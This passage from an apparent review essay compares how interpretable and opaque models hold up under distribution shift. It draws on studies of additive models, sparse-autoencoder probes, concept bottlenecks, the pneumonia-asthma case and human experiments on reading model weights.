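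Knowing the direction of a shift can make the worst case less extreme. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, assume a covariate shift in which cases further along some ordering become steadily more common relative to the source. They tested this on prediction intervals for wine quality, with white wines as the source and red wines as the target. The ordinary worst-case method made the intervals extremely wide, while theirs reached the intended 90% coverage without much widening. They estimated the ordering from unlabelled red wines, but hospital staff might supply one from experience.

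Suppose Boston's patients are 60% mild, 20% moderate and 20% severe cases, and the opaque model leads the interpretable one by 4 points on mild cases, trails by 12 on moderate ones and leads by 14 on severe ones. If the mix can change in any way, the ranking can reverse for any α below 0.8, because the target could have many more moderate cases. But if the new hospital's patients are sicker, so that the severe share is multiplied by at least as much as the moderate share, and the moderate share by at least as much as the mild share, the opaque model always leads by at least 1 point overall.

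### When the same model wins at every plausible α

If one model stays ahead in the worst-case difference down to the smallest plausible α, no change in patient mix within that limit can reverse the ranking, so the developer doesn't need to know the new hospital's mix. This assumes that the chosen variables capture the relevant differences between patients, that the models' error rates for each type of patient stay the same at the new hospital, and that the test had enough patients to measure those rates.

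The result is strongest when one model has the lower error rate on every type of patient. If the interpretable model erred on 35% of complex patients instead of 14%, the opaque model's error rate would be 7 points lower on routine patients and 5 points lower on complex ones. No mix of the two patient types could produce a tie, so the directional s-value would be 0. The opaque model could still be wrong on up to 30% of patients at the new hospital, so the developer would know which model to prefer but not whether either was good enough to use.

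With the original error rates, the choice depends on whether complex patients will make up more than about 30% of the total. The new hospital's planners may be able to estimate that share before it admits anyone.

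## What direct comparisons have found

A developer who knows nothing about the target can still look at how readable and opaque models have compared elsewhere. If readable models regularly performed better after a shift, that would be a reason to choose the scorecard when it ties with the boosted trees in Boston. Only a few studies have tested both kinds of model this way, and most used data on materials, houses, text or images. The readable model did better in some studies and the opaque one in others, partly because of how the researchers set up the tests.

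### One-feature formulas against forests and neural networks

*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2023) compared very simple formulas with random forests and neural networks on nine scientific datasets. The tasks included predicting the strength of concrete, the noise of an aircraft wing and the weight of a fish.

The team split each dataset at random ten times to test interpolation. To test extrapolation, it grouped similar cases into clusters and assigned whole clusters to training, validation or testing, again ten times. The readable model came from a search:

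1. Raise the original features to various powers, or take their logarithms.
2. Multiply between two and five of the results, picked at random, to make a new feature. Repeat this 500,000 times.
3. Keep the new feature that correlates best with the outcome on the validation cases.
4. Fit a straight line to that single feature on the training cases.

For concrete strength, one such feature was √cement × age^(1/4) ÷ (√fine aggregate × water^(3/2)). A reader can compute it with a calculator and see from the formula that more cement and less water make stronger concrete.

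The team divided each model's typical error by the spread of the outcomes in the test set. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is about as bad as always predicting the average. These are the medians:

| | Formula's error | Opaque models' error | Splits on which the opaque model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| Cluster splits | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

The opaque models' error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by about a fifth. The formula therefore had a much smaller shift gap, but the opaque models still predicted slightly better. Neither did well on the cluster splits, where the formula explained about 34% of the variation in the outcome (an error of 0.81) and the opaque models about 41% (an error of 0.77).

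Part of the forests' loss probably comes from how trees behave outside their training range. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a leaf, and its outermost leaf also covers every case beyond the training range. Suppose a hospital stay costs $100 for each year of the patient's age, and the training patients are 40 to 80 years old. The tree's last leaf might cover everyone over 76, with an average cost of $7,800. The tree predicts $7,800 for a patient of 95, while a straight line predicts $9,500. A forest averages many trees and boosting adds them up, so their predictions also stay constant beyond the training range.

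Whether this flatness does harm depends on how costs change beyond the training data. If they keep rising with age, the line is right and the tree is $1,700 too low. If they level off at $8,000, the line is $1,500 too high and the tree only $200 too low. Flatness also can't explain the neural networks' errors, because networks of the kind the team used continue in straight lines outside the data, though often at the wrong slope.

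The design gave the formula an advantage because the search chose each formula by its fit to a labelled validation cluster, which the opaque models never used. A scorecard would have a similar advantage if its developer had tried 500,000 versions at a second hospital while the trees were trained only on Boston data. The team also left the opaque models at their default settings, reasoning that tuning often improves interpolation and may harm extrapolation. Tuning on held-out clusters might have made these models stronger.

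The results varied a great deal between datasets, and the formula extrapolated best where it already described the data well. Muckley and colleagues found that it almost always beat the opaque models at extrapolating fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules. On those two datasets, the best features alone typically accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the outcome, and the formula also did about as well as the opaque models on random splits.

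### An additive model against boosted trees

Dimitriadis and colleagues compared an additive model with LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, on regression datasets with numerical features. They created the shift by holding out a compact region of each dataset. A search algorithm proposed a region, then adjusted it to worsen the predictions made there by a simple learner trained on the remaining cases. The comparison used only the hardest regions from this search.

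The team scored both models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the test cases' average, and negative for anything worse. R² fell less for the additive model on 18 of 22 datasets. Its average advantage was 0.247, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.49 and a bootstrap p-value of 0.006.

Additive structure could help with a hole of this kind because the training data usually still cover each feature's full range. In this made-up example, the models predict days in hospital and have never seen an older patient with a fast heart rate:

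| | Normal heart rate | Fast heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 4 days | 8 days |
| Older patients | 7 days | No training cases |

A model that adds one effect for age and another for heart rate predicts 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 days for the missing group. A tree that splits on heart rate predicts 8 days, because its fast-rate leaf contains only younger patients. The additive model is right if the two effects add up, but the tree is right if doctors move older patients with fast heart rates to another hospital after 8 days.

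Much of the average advantage comes from two datasets, laptop prices (2.12) and treasury (1.25). Without them, the average falls from 0.247 to about 0.10. The median over all 22 datasets is about 0.12. Laptop prices perhaps should have been left out, because one of the team's rules excluded any dataset on which both models scored below zero after the cut, and the paper's table of R² values lists −0.01 and −2.36 for laptop prices. But the table of drops implies a score just above zero for the additive model, which conflicts with the R² table.

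The exclusion rules matter because they depended on the results. The team started with 40 datasets and dropped 18 because both models failed after the cut, both still scored above 0.9, or neither had done well on ordinary test data. Each rule is reasonable, since there is little use in choosing between two models that both fail, but together they also removed the additive model's worst failures. On two datasets, cpu-act and cpu-small, its R² after the cut was −111 and −232, compared with about −5.5 for LightGBM. Its typical errors there were roughly 11 and 15 times the spread of the outcomes, while LightGBM's were about two and a half times. A smooth curve can be far from the truth where it has no data, whereas a tree's predictions stay close to the outcomes in its training data.

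The paper tests differences in how far R² fell, but a user choosing a model needs the levels after the shift. The supplementary table gives R² for all 40 datasets, so anyone can count how often the additive model was ahead:

| | Ahead before the cut | Ahead after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 22 datasets in the comparison | 15 | 16 |
| 18 excluded datasets | 8 | 6 |
| All 40 | 23 | 22 |

Across all 40 datasets, the additive model led about as often after the shift as before it. On 33 of the 40, the model that was ahead on ordinary test data was also ahead in the hole, so choosing by ordinary R² would have picked the better model most of the time.

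The learner used in the search may also have influenced which model did better. For 28 datasets the team used a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the outcomes of similar training cases much as a tree's leaf does, so the regions where it predicts badly may be especially hard for trees. The additive model was ahead after the cut on 17 of these 28 datasets, but on only 5 of the 12 for which the search used support vector regression, a smoother method. With so few datasets this difference could be chance, although the team says that the choice of learner materially affected which datasets the search could break.

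The experiment also tested a gap inside the training data, not extrapolation beyond it, so it doesn't show which model would do better for patients older than any in Boston. The additive model's curves go flat at the edge of the training range, as a tree's predictions do, although the model also has some linear terms that continue. LightGBM was the only opaque model in the comparison, so the additive model's advantage could come from using smooth curves instead of steps. A neural network might have the same advantage without being interpretable.

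This additive model is not very easy to read either. It includes a surface for every pair of features, so it needs eight curves and 28 surfaces for a dataset about concrete that has eight features. The team found that a version without the pairs predicted less well. The 15-variable scorecard is much simpler than this additive model, so the additive model's good result is weak evidence for the scorecard.

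### Differences among readable models

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, used far more data but tested no opaque model. They ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 137 for regression and 79 for classification. Their methods included linear models, small decision trees, two kinds of additive model and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. They also counted nearest-neighbour models as interpretable, although these models rely on the whole training set, which a person can't take in.

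The regression tests created a shift by sorting the cases by outcome and holding out a quarter of them. For example, a model might train on the cheaper three quarters of houses and then price the most expensive quarter. The explainable boosting machine (an additive model that builds its curves from small trees), symbolic regression and an additive neural network performed best both on ordinary data and under this shift. Single decision trees and polynomial regression fell in the rankings, while linear models with a penalty on large weights tended to hold up better.

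The decision trees' fall is expected given their structure. Each prediction is an average of training prices, so a tree can't predict a price above the highest one in its training data. A linear model can predict higher prices. But this test is unusually harsh, because a hospital rarely receives only patients whose outcomes fall outside the range in the training data.

For classification, the team changed how common the positive outcome was, by up to a factor of two. The methods' rankings overlapped too much to give a clear order, though the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly. This test is weak evidence of how well a model copes with unfamiliar patients, because it mainly changes how common each outcome is. The team also used the F1 score, which depends directly on that frequency.

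Billa and colleagues also tried to use a dataset's characteristics, such as its size and how close to linear it was, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked fairly well for ordinary regression tests, less well under the shift, and hardly at all for classification. A hospital therefore can't rely on a general description of its data to choose even among interpretable models.

The study helps in choosing which readable model to compare with an opaque one. A plain linear regression that loses to boosted trees may be a poor representative of readable models, because an additive model or a short formula often predicts better than linear regression, including under distribution shift.

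### Labelled features inside a language model

Researchers have also run comparisons on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe might detect, for example, whether a text mentions a living room. A linear probe gives each number a weight. Its form is simple, but nobody can interpret the weights because the individual numbers have no clear meaning.

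Researchers try to give a language model's activations readable meanings by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They label each feature by looking at the texts that trigger it. A probe built on these features is a short weighted sum with readable labels, but it is only partly interpretable because the language model and the autoencoder that compute the features remain opaque. Researchers can still compare it with a probe on the raw activations, since the two linear classifiers differ mainly in whether their inputs have readable labels.

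Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on activations from the language model Gemma 2. For eight tasks, they trained both kinds of probe on ordinary examples and tested them on 300 shifted ones. The shifts included translating the text into another language and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The linear probes generally did better on the shifted examples, and had also done better on average in ordinary tests on 113 datasets.

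One apparent benefit of labelled features is that a person can remove those that look irrelevant. The team tested this on three tasks where the labelled probe had generalised badly. For each task, one language model described the eight most useful features, and a second, told to put likely spurious ones last, ranked them by relevance. The team then rebuilt the probe with fewer features. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for detecting "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. For the third task, recognising politicians, the paper describes a change of 0.077 as an increase but concludes that the probe needs all eight features, so it is unclear whether the AUROC rose or fell.

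These gains were small because the relevant features were failing too, which removing spurious features could not fix. The feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French. It responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one. Its label was accurate for the texts researchers had looked at, and a sensible reviewer would have kept the feature, but the label did not indicate that it worked mainly in English.

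Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, used a more abstract task, which was to detect whether the language model has the information to answer a question. They trained probes on questions about short passages. On similar questions, the best single labelled features were right about 80% of the time and the linear probes about 90%. They then tested both on other kinds of question, with mixed results:

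| New questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Equations with missing values | Several features and the linear probe did well |
| Short questions about passages | A few features matched the linear probe |
| Questions about celebrities' ages | A few features did well and the linear probe did badly |
| Yes-or-no questions | The features did badly |

These results come from one layer of the network. Both kinds of probe generally did worse at an earlier layer. The team did find features there that worked well for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions, but they were not the features that had looked best on the training task. Combining several features improved accuracy on familiar questions but not on new ones.

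A developer looking for a robust readable model faces the same obstacle. Rudin's large set of near-best models may well contain a simple one that would do well at the heart centre. But the search through labelled features found the good features only when it had answers to the new questions. The developer would still have to test readable candidates on the target, or on something like it.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear probes are not robust either. A language model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in its activations, so the concepts have to overlap. Suppose the activations are two numbers, and concept A adds (1, 0) to them, B adds (0, 1) and C adds (−2, −1). Every training text contains either A and B, giving (1, 1), or B and C, giving (−2, 0). A linear probe for A that draws its boundary halfway between these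 two points makes no errors in training. A new text with A and C gives (−1, −1), which falls on the wrong side of the boundary, so the probe misses A. A method that had the numbers each concept adds could identify A and C, because neither of the other two pairs gives (−1, −1).

The team tested this on artificial data with known concepts, holding out some combinations of concepts for the test. A method given the true directions was right about 97% of the time on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. An older technique, which learns the directions and then solves a separate problem for each input, reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe. Their learned directions were substantially wrong, and a better way of using those directions did not help.

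These experiments suggest that features matching real concepts could make a classifier easier to read and more robust, but that current autoencoders don't find such features reliably. The evidence from real language models is weaker because the team could test them only on familiar kinds of text. Across eight datasets with a small Gemma 2 model, the older technique averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the autoencoder 94.6%.

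Sparse autoencoders have done better in image recognition. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on their features were more accurate on shifted images than those built on the original activations. The paper speculates that training the autoencoder on ImageNet first made the classes easier to predict. If so, at least part of the gain came from an extra round of training on relevant images, which the original activations did not get.

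### Concept bottlenecks in image classifiers

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that predicts only from its scores for a list of named concepts. A bird classifier, for example, might score "red wing" and "hooked beak", then choose a species from a weighted sum of those scores. A person can read the weighted sum, but an opaque network still computes the scores.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on ImageNet photos and on photos of 200 bird species, adding ten kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and missing pixels. At the harshest setting, the models' average accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35% on ImageNet, and from 75–78% to 16–29% on the birds.

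All three models used the same image network, CLIP, so the team could also train a plain linear classifier directly on CLIP's output. This classifier was more accurate than every concept bottleneck model on both clean and corrupted images, so the concept layer made predictions easier to read but less accurate.

The corruptions changed the concept scores far more than they did CLIP's output. At the harshest setting on ImageNet, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of images, depending on the model. A user would still see a prediction and a list of concepts, with no sign that most of the list had changed.

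Removing concepts helped more here than it had in the language-model study. The team corrupted the training images, measured how much each concept's score changed, dropped the concepts whose scores changed most and retrained the final step. On moderately corrupted images, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the bird images. Dropping the same number of concepts at random never helped.

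Kantamneni and colleagues chose features based on their descriptions, whereas Zhang, Prasse and colleagues chose concepts based on how they behaved under a simulated shift. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for the sizes of their gains to be comparable. But a stability test would have exposed the problem with the living-room feature, if someone had thought to include French, and the problem was not clear from the feature's description. The simulated corruption also has to resemble the real one to some extent, although the ranking of concepts was similar when Zhang, Prasse and colleagues left out one kind of corruption.

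In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a concept bottleneck with a standard classifier that shared its underlying network. They used an image generator to alter images, either by adding noise to the code from which the generator builds an image or by switching individual attributes, such as a bird's colouring, on or off. They then counted how often each classifier changed its prediction.

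On bird images, the concept bottleneck changed its prediction more often than the opaque classifier at every strength of both kinds of change. Only the difference for five switched attributes remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On a simpler dataset with ten categories, both classifiers hardly ever changed their predictions. A further analysis measured how many attribute changes a prediction could provably withstand. Which classifier did better depended on the task, even within one dataset.

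The study was partly meant to explain why earlier results disagreed. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) had found that concept bottlenecks made final predictions more robust to weak and moderate attacks, whereas Sinha and colleagues (2023) had found that the concept scores were easy to disturb. Both findings can be true, because a disturbed score changes the prediction only if the final step gives it enough weight.

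The number of changed predictions also doesn't measure accuracy. Switching five of a bird's 15 attributes may produce an image of another species, in which case a classifier that kept its old answer would be wrong. The results are therefore better evidence of how sensitive the two classifiers are than of which one a user should choose.

### Why the results differ

The type of shift explains part of the disagreement. A linear model predicts well beyond the range of the training data if the trend continues. An additive model does well on new combinations of familiar values if the features' effects are additive. A concept bottleneck model has neither advantage when noise corrupts the image from which it computes its concepts. Interpretable models differ so much in structure that there is little reason to expect them all to respond to a shift in the same way.

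Most of these studies also leave out concept shift, in which the correct answer for a given case changes (the term is unrelated to the concepts in a bottleneck model). This kind of shift did the most damage in the WhyShift data. Clusters of materials, gaps in a dataset, translated sentences and noisy photos all leave the correct answer largely unchanged. None of these comparisons shows whether concept shift would reduce the accuracy of a scorecard more than that of a set of boosted trees.

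The quality of the features matters at least as much as the form of the model. The one-feature formulas did better where a good physical description existed, and the labelled language-model features did worse where they had learned an English phrase instead of an idea. A scorecard or a boosted-tree model probably has more stable inputs if it uses age and urine output than if it uses a hospital's ward codes.

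Some apparent advantages also shrink against a stronger baseline. An earlier study reported a slight advantage for labelled features when it combined information from every word of a text. In ordinary tests on 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat standard probes that used only the last word 19.6% of the time. When the standard probes also used every word, the figure fell to 8.7%. The additive-model study included only one opaque model and the formula study used default settings, so their results could need similar corrections.

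What the studies have in common is that the model with the better ordinary results usually stayed ahead:

| Comparison | Ordinary test | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature formula and opaque models | Opaque ahead on 87% of splits | Opaque ahead on 60% |
| Additive model and LightGBM, all 40 datasets | Additive ahead on 23 | Additive ahead on 22 |
| Labelled features and linear probe, eight shifted tasks | Linear probe usually ahead | Linear probe usually ahead |
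| Single labelled features and linear probe, answerable questions | Linear probe ahead | Mixed |
| Concept bottlenecks and linear classifier, images | Linear classifier ahead | Linear classifier ahead |

This fits the evidence for accuracy on the line and has the same weakness. In the formula study, a large lead shrank to almost nothing, so a small lead could easily reverse. If the boosted trees lead by 5 points in Boston, the heart centre has some reason to expect a smaller lead on its own patients. But these studies don't justify predicting that the scorecard will win because it is readable.

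The medical evidence is even thinner, as the warfarin and sepsis comparisons don't show whether a readable or an opaque model would do better at a new hospital. The team behind the Boston scorecard could find out by running the scorecard, forests and boosted trees on the data it has from other American hospitals. If the team reported the differences for each hospital, the heart centre would learn more from them than from any of the comparisons above.

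## What reading a model adds to testing it

Defenders of readable models have an argument that does not depend on such comparisons. The heart centre's staff can work out in advance how the scorecard will treat any patient, so perhaps they need less evidence from their own patients before trusting it. Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher who develops additive models, made a stronger claim in a talk on machine learning in healthcare. He argued that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUROC of 0.95 on test data, would be unsafe to use until a human expert had understood and edited it.

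Reading a model can show what it will predict, but not whether the prediction will be right. The Boston scorecard adds 13 points for any age above 80, so a reader knows that a 97-year-old patient gets the same points for age as an 82-year-old. The reader can't learn from the scorecard whether the two patients face the same risk.

Staff can sometimes learn the predictions without a readable model. Once the centre has its patients' charts, it can run the boosted trees on them and see every result. Reading a model helps most before the charts exist, or when nobody has thought of the case that will go wrong. One line of the scorecard applies to every patient above 80, whereas a run of the trees gives the result for only one.

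### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known case for reading a model comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

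The project also tried a program that learns readable rules. One rule it learned was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia.

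A hospital that followed such a model would have classed people with asthma as low-risk and sent some of them home without the care that had kept their death rate down. Using the model would have caused a concept shift, because the hospital would have treated patients with the same charts differently than before.

Tests on labelled data, even from other hospitals, would not have exposed the problem if those hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care. Their asthma patients would also have survived more often, so a model with the asthma rule would have scored better than one without it. Exposing the problem required knowing how hospitals treat asthma, or running a trial in which the model's predictions affected admissions.

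The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing that variable, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that they could change.

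The case is weaker evidence against opaque models than it may seem. Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the rule, and the harm is hypothetical because no hospital used them. An analyst who suspected the problem could have run a network twice on each patient, with and without asthma, and compared the predicted risks. The readable rules gave the researchers a reason to suspect the problem. A developer could get part of that benefit by fitting a readable model to the same data as a check before deploying the trees, but the trees might have learned other harmful patterns that the check would miss.

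Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly above random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The original project's researchers had not recognised either of these last two patterns, so having readable models did not guarantee that they would find every problem.

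An expert can repair an additive model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, but the data don't show how much higher the risk should be. Suppose the term lowers the log-odds of death by 0.5. A patient whose other variables imply an 11% risk then gets a prediction of about 7%, and deleting the term restores the 11%. The true risk without intensive care might be 15% or 30%, and the records can't show which if nearly all such patients went to intensive care. The repaired model would probably also do slightly worse on an ordinary test, because the asthma patients in the records did die less often.

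The heart centre could run the old and new versions on its charts and count how many predictions the repair changes. Even 12 changes in 1,000 patients could matter a great deal if those are the patients a hospital would wrongly send home.

### Curves where there are no data

An additive model's curves show how it will score every value of a variable, including values that no training patient had. In the pneumonia model, the heart-rate curve was high for very slow and very fast rates and flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When Caruana and colleagues looked into the flat stretch, they found no patients in that range. The data gave a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that the rate was normal or had not been measured.

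Suppose a new hospital records every heart rate. Most of its patients will fall in the empty range, and someone reading the model can see what score they will get. The old data recorded similar patients as having a heart rate of 0, so the reader also knows that they should get roughly the score the model gives to 0, and can see both the error and how to correct it.

The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, shows a similar problem. The model predicts a lower risk for patients with no test result, probably because doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy. A hospital that tests everyone would have no missing results for the model to use.

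A curve alone doesn't show which parts have data behind them, so Caruana and colleagues recommend printing a histogram of the patients with each one. They also retrained the model on 100 resampled versions of the data and used the spread of the results as error bars. They suspected that a fall in predicted risk above age 100 was not real, because the error bars there were wide and few patients were over 95. A developer can draw the same histogram for an opaque model, but the additive model's curve also shows how the model will treat values with few or no patients.

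Curves for single variables can't reveal missing combinations, such as the older patients with fast heart rates in the earlier example. The pneumonia model had surfaces for only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of variables. Large models are also hard to read in full. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the team's model had more than 4,000 terms. They explained it by showing the six most important terms for each of three patients. This helps explain those predictions, but it doesn't help a reader foresee how the model would treat an unfamiliar kind of patient.

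The curves also depend on which model the developer trained. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, note that additive models with similar accuracy can explain the same relationships differently. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a correlated variable and retraining would change the other curves. If a developer removed asthma and retrained, part of its effect might move to wheezing, another of the 46 variables.

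### Reading the inside of a neural network

If researchers could predict an opaque model's behaviour from its internal workings, interpretable models would lose some of their advantage. To test whether they can, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, to classify strings of parentheses.

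A network could classify every training string correctly either by checking whether it had as many opening as closing parentheses or by checking whether they nested properly. For example, (()) passes both checks and ((() fails both. The team then tested the networks on strings such as ))((, which have equal counts but don't nest.

All the networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, but they differed widely on the new ones. Of these networks, 66 accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 classified the new strings by their first symbol alone, which they did not do on ordinary strings.

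To predict which rule a network would follow, the team looked at its attention heads, the parts that decide how much weight to give each symbol. In some networks, a head distinguished points in the string where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from other points. The team needed only ordinary strings to find such heads. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings, but only 68% of those that followed the rule had such a head.

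The team also measured how well different kinds of information ranked networks it had held out. The scores are AUROCs for picking out the networks that follow the nesting rule:

| Information used | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone, such as number of layers | 0.95 | 0.54 |

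Knowing how the network was trained was more useful than looking inside it for familiar settings, but almost useless for unfamiliar ones, where the attention patterns still helped. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, worked as well as the interpretable head. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network's internals contain information about its behaviour on new data, but weaker evidence that a person has to understand the internals to use that information.

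The team tested whether these heads carry out the nesting check by using ablation, disabling part of a network to see what changes. They forced every head to give all symbols equal weight. Networks with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less on the new strings, as expected if the heads carry out the check. Networks with the other type followed it more, so those heads had been hindering the rule, even though their presence had predicted that a network would follow it. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so an ablation test on familiar data would have shown little of either effect.

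In a second experiment, 79 networks turned English statements into questions. One attention pattern again predicted which rule a network would follow (AUROC 0.76), but disabling the heads that produced it changed almost nothing. By contrast, Li and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that features with a causal role predicted a model's errors better than features without one.

Repeating this for the heart centre's trees would be hard. The team knew the two main rules in advance, built strings that distinguished them, and had hundreds of networks to check the prediction on. A hospital has one set of trees and no list of the rules they might have learned. The method also predicts which rule a network will follow, not which rule is right. In the parentheses task, nesting counts as correct only because the team chose to score it that way.

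*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretation could become a way of evaluating models if it met scientific standards. A claim about how a model works should be falsifiable, meaning some test could prove it wrong. It should also be reproducible across training runs and new data, and predict what the model will do under new conditions.

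Their main example is a translation model whose training data contain no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that responds to the male doctors could represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data can't show which. The two interpretations predict different responses to a female doctor. Interpreting the neuron therefore helps a researcher choose a test case from outside the training data, but the researcher still has to run the test to find out which interpretation is right.

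Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods and find that none clearly meets all three standards. They judge that concept bottleneck models meet the standard for falsifiability but not the one for prediction. They judge that the study of attention patterns meets none of the three. On prediction, that seems too harsh given Li and colleagues' results, at least for small artificial tasks.

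Claims about a short scorecard's predictions easily meet these standards, because anyone can add up the points. The claim that asthma patients would die more often if hospitals sent them home is also falsifiable, but testing it requires evidence about patients.

### Explanations when nobody knows what to look for

A hospital might use an opaque model with software that explains it, hoping to get the benefits of both kinds of model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such explanations reveal that an image classifier relies on something irrelevant, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to some training images, always of the same class. They then compared faulty classifiers that assigned more than 85%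 of other images to that class once the tag, pattern or blur was added with sound classifiers that did so less than 10% of the time.

They tried three types of explanation. One highlights the pixels that affected a prediction, another measures how much the classifier relies on concepts the user names, and the third lists the most influential training images. The explanations could reveal a visible signal such as the tag when the user already suspected it and tested images that contained it. They were unreliable when the user did not know what to look for, and were generally poor at revealing the blurred background. The pixel method also tended to highlight the tag when the classifier was ignoring it, so it could raise false alarms.

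The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. These are the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, told about possible signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
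| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, those who saw an explanation were less keen on the faulty classifier than those who saw none, but their median answer was neutral. Only people who had been warned and saw the named concepts tended to reject it.

These results are about images and about explanations added to opaque models, so they aren't evidence against a scorecard. A hospital tag can affect the Boston scorecard only if it is one of the 15 listed variables, and a reader can check all 15 without already suspecting a problem. But a listed variable can still carry a hidden signal, as the missing blood test did in the pneumonia data.

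### Whether readers notice the errors

Rudin's argument that users can troubleshoot a readable model depends on their noticing when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people that tested whether they do. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two variables or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on the apartments used to compare the groups.

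People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box followed that model, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The team also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

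In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the two groups then corrected its errors equally well. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the weights again did worse, but the difference essentially disappeared among people who got one. The team's explanation is that the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

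The participants were members of the public using one simple model, and doctors who know their patients might do better. The model's weights distracted participants judging one apartment at a time, but helped the researchers, who had studied the model beforehand. They used the large bathroom weight to design apartments on which the model would fail, and note that this would have been harder with a black box.

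No direct replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but two newer experiments are related. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. Those who saw an additive model's curves were off by 109 bikes on average, and those who did not were off by 116, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team estimated that reliably detecting an effect that small would take more than 1,200 people. The study measured overall accuracy and willingness to use the model, not whether people caught particular errors.

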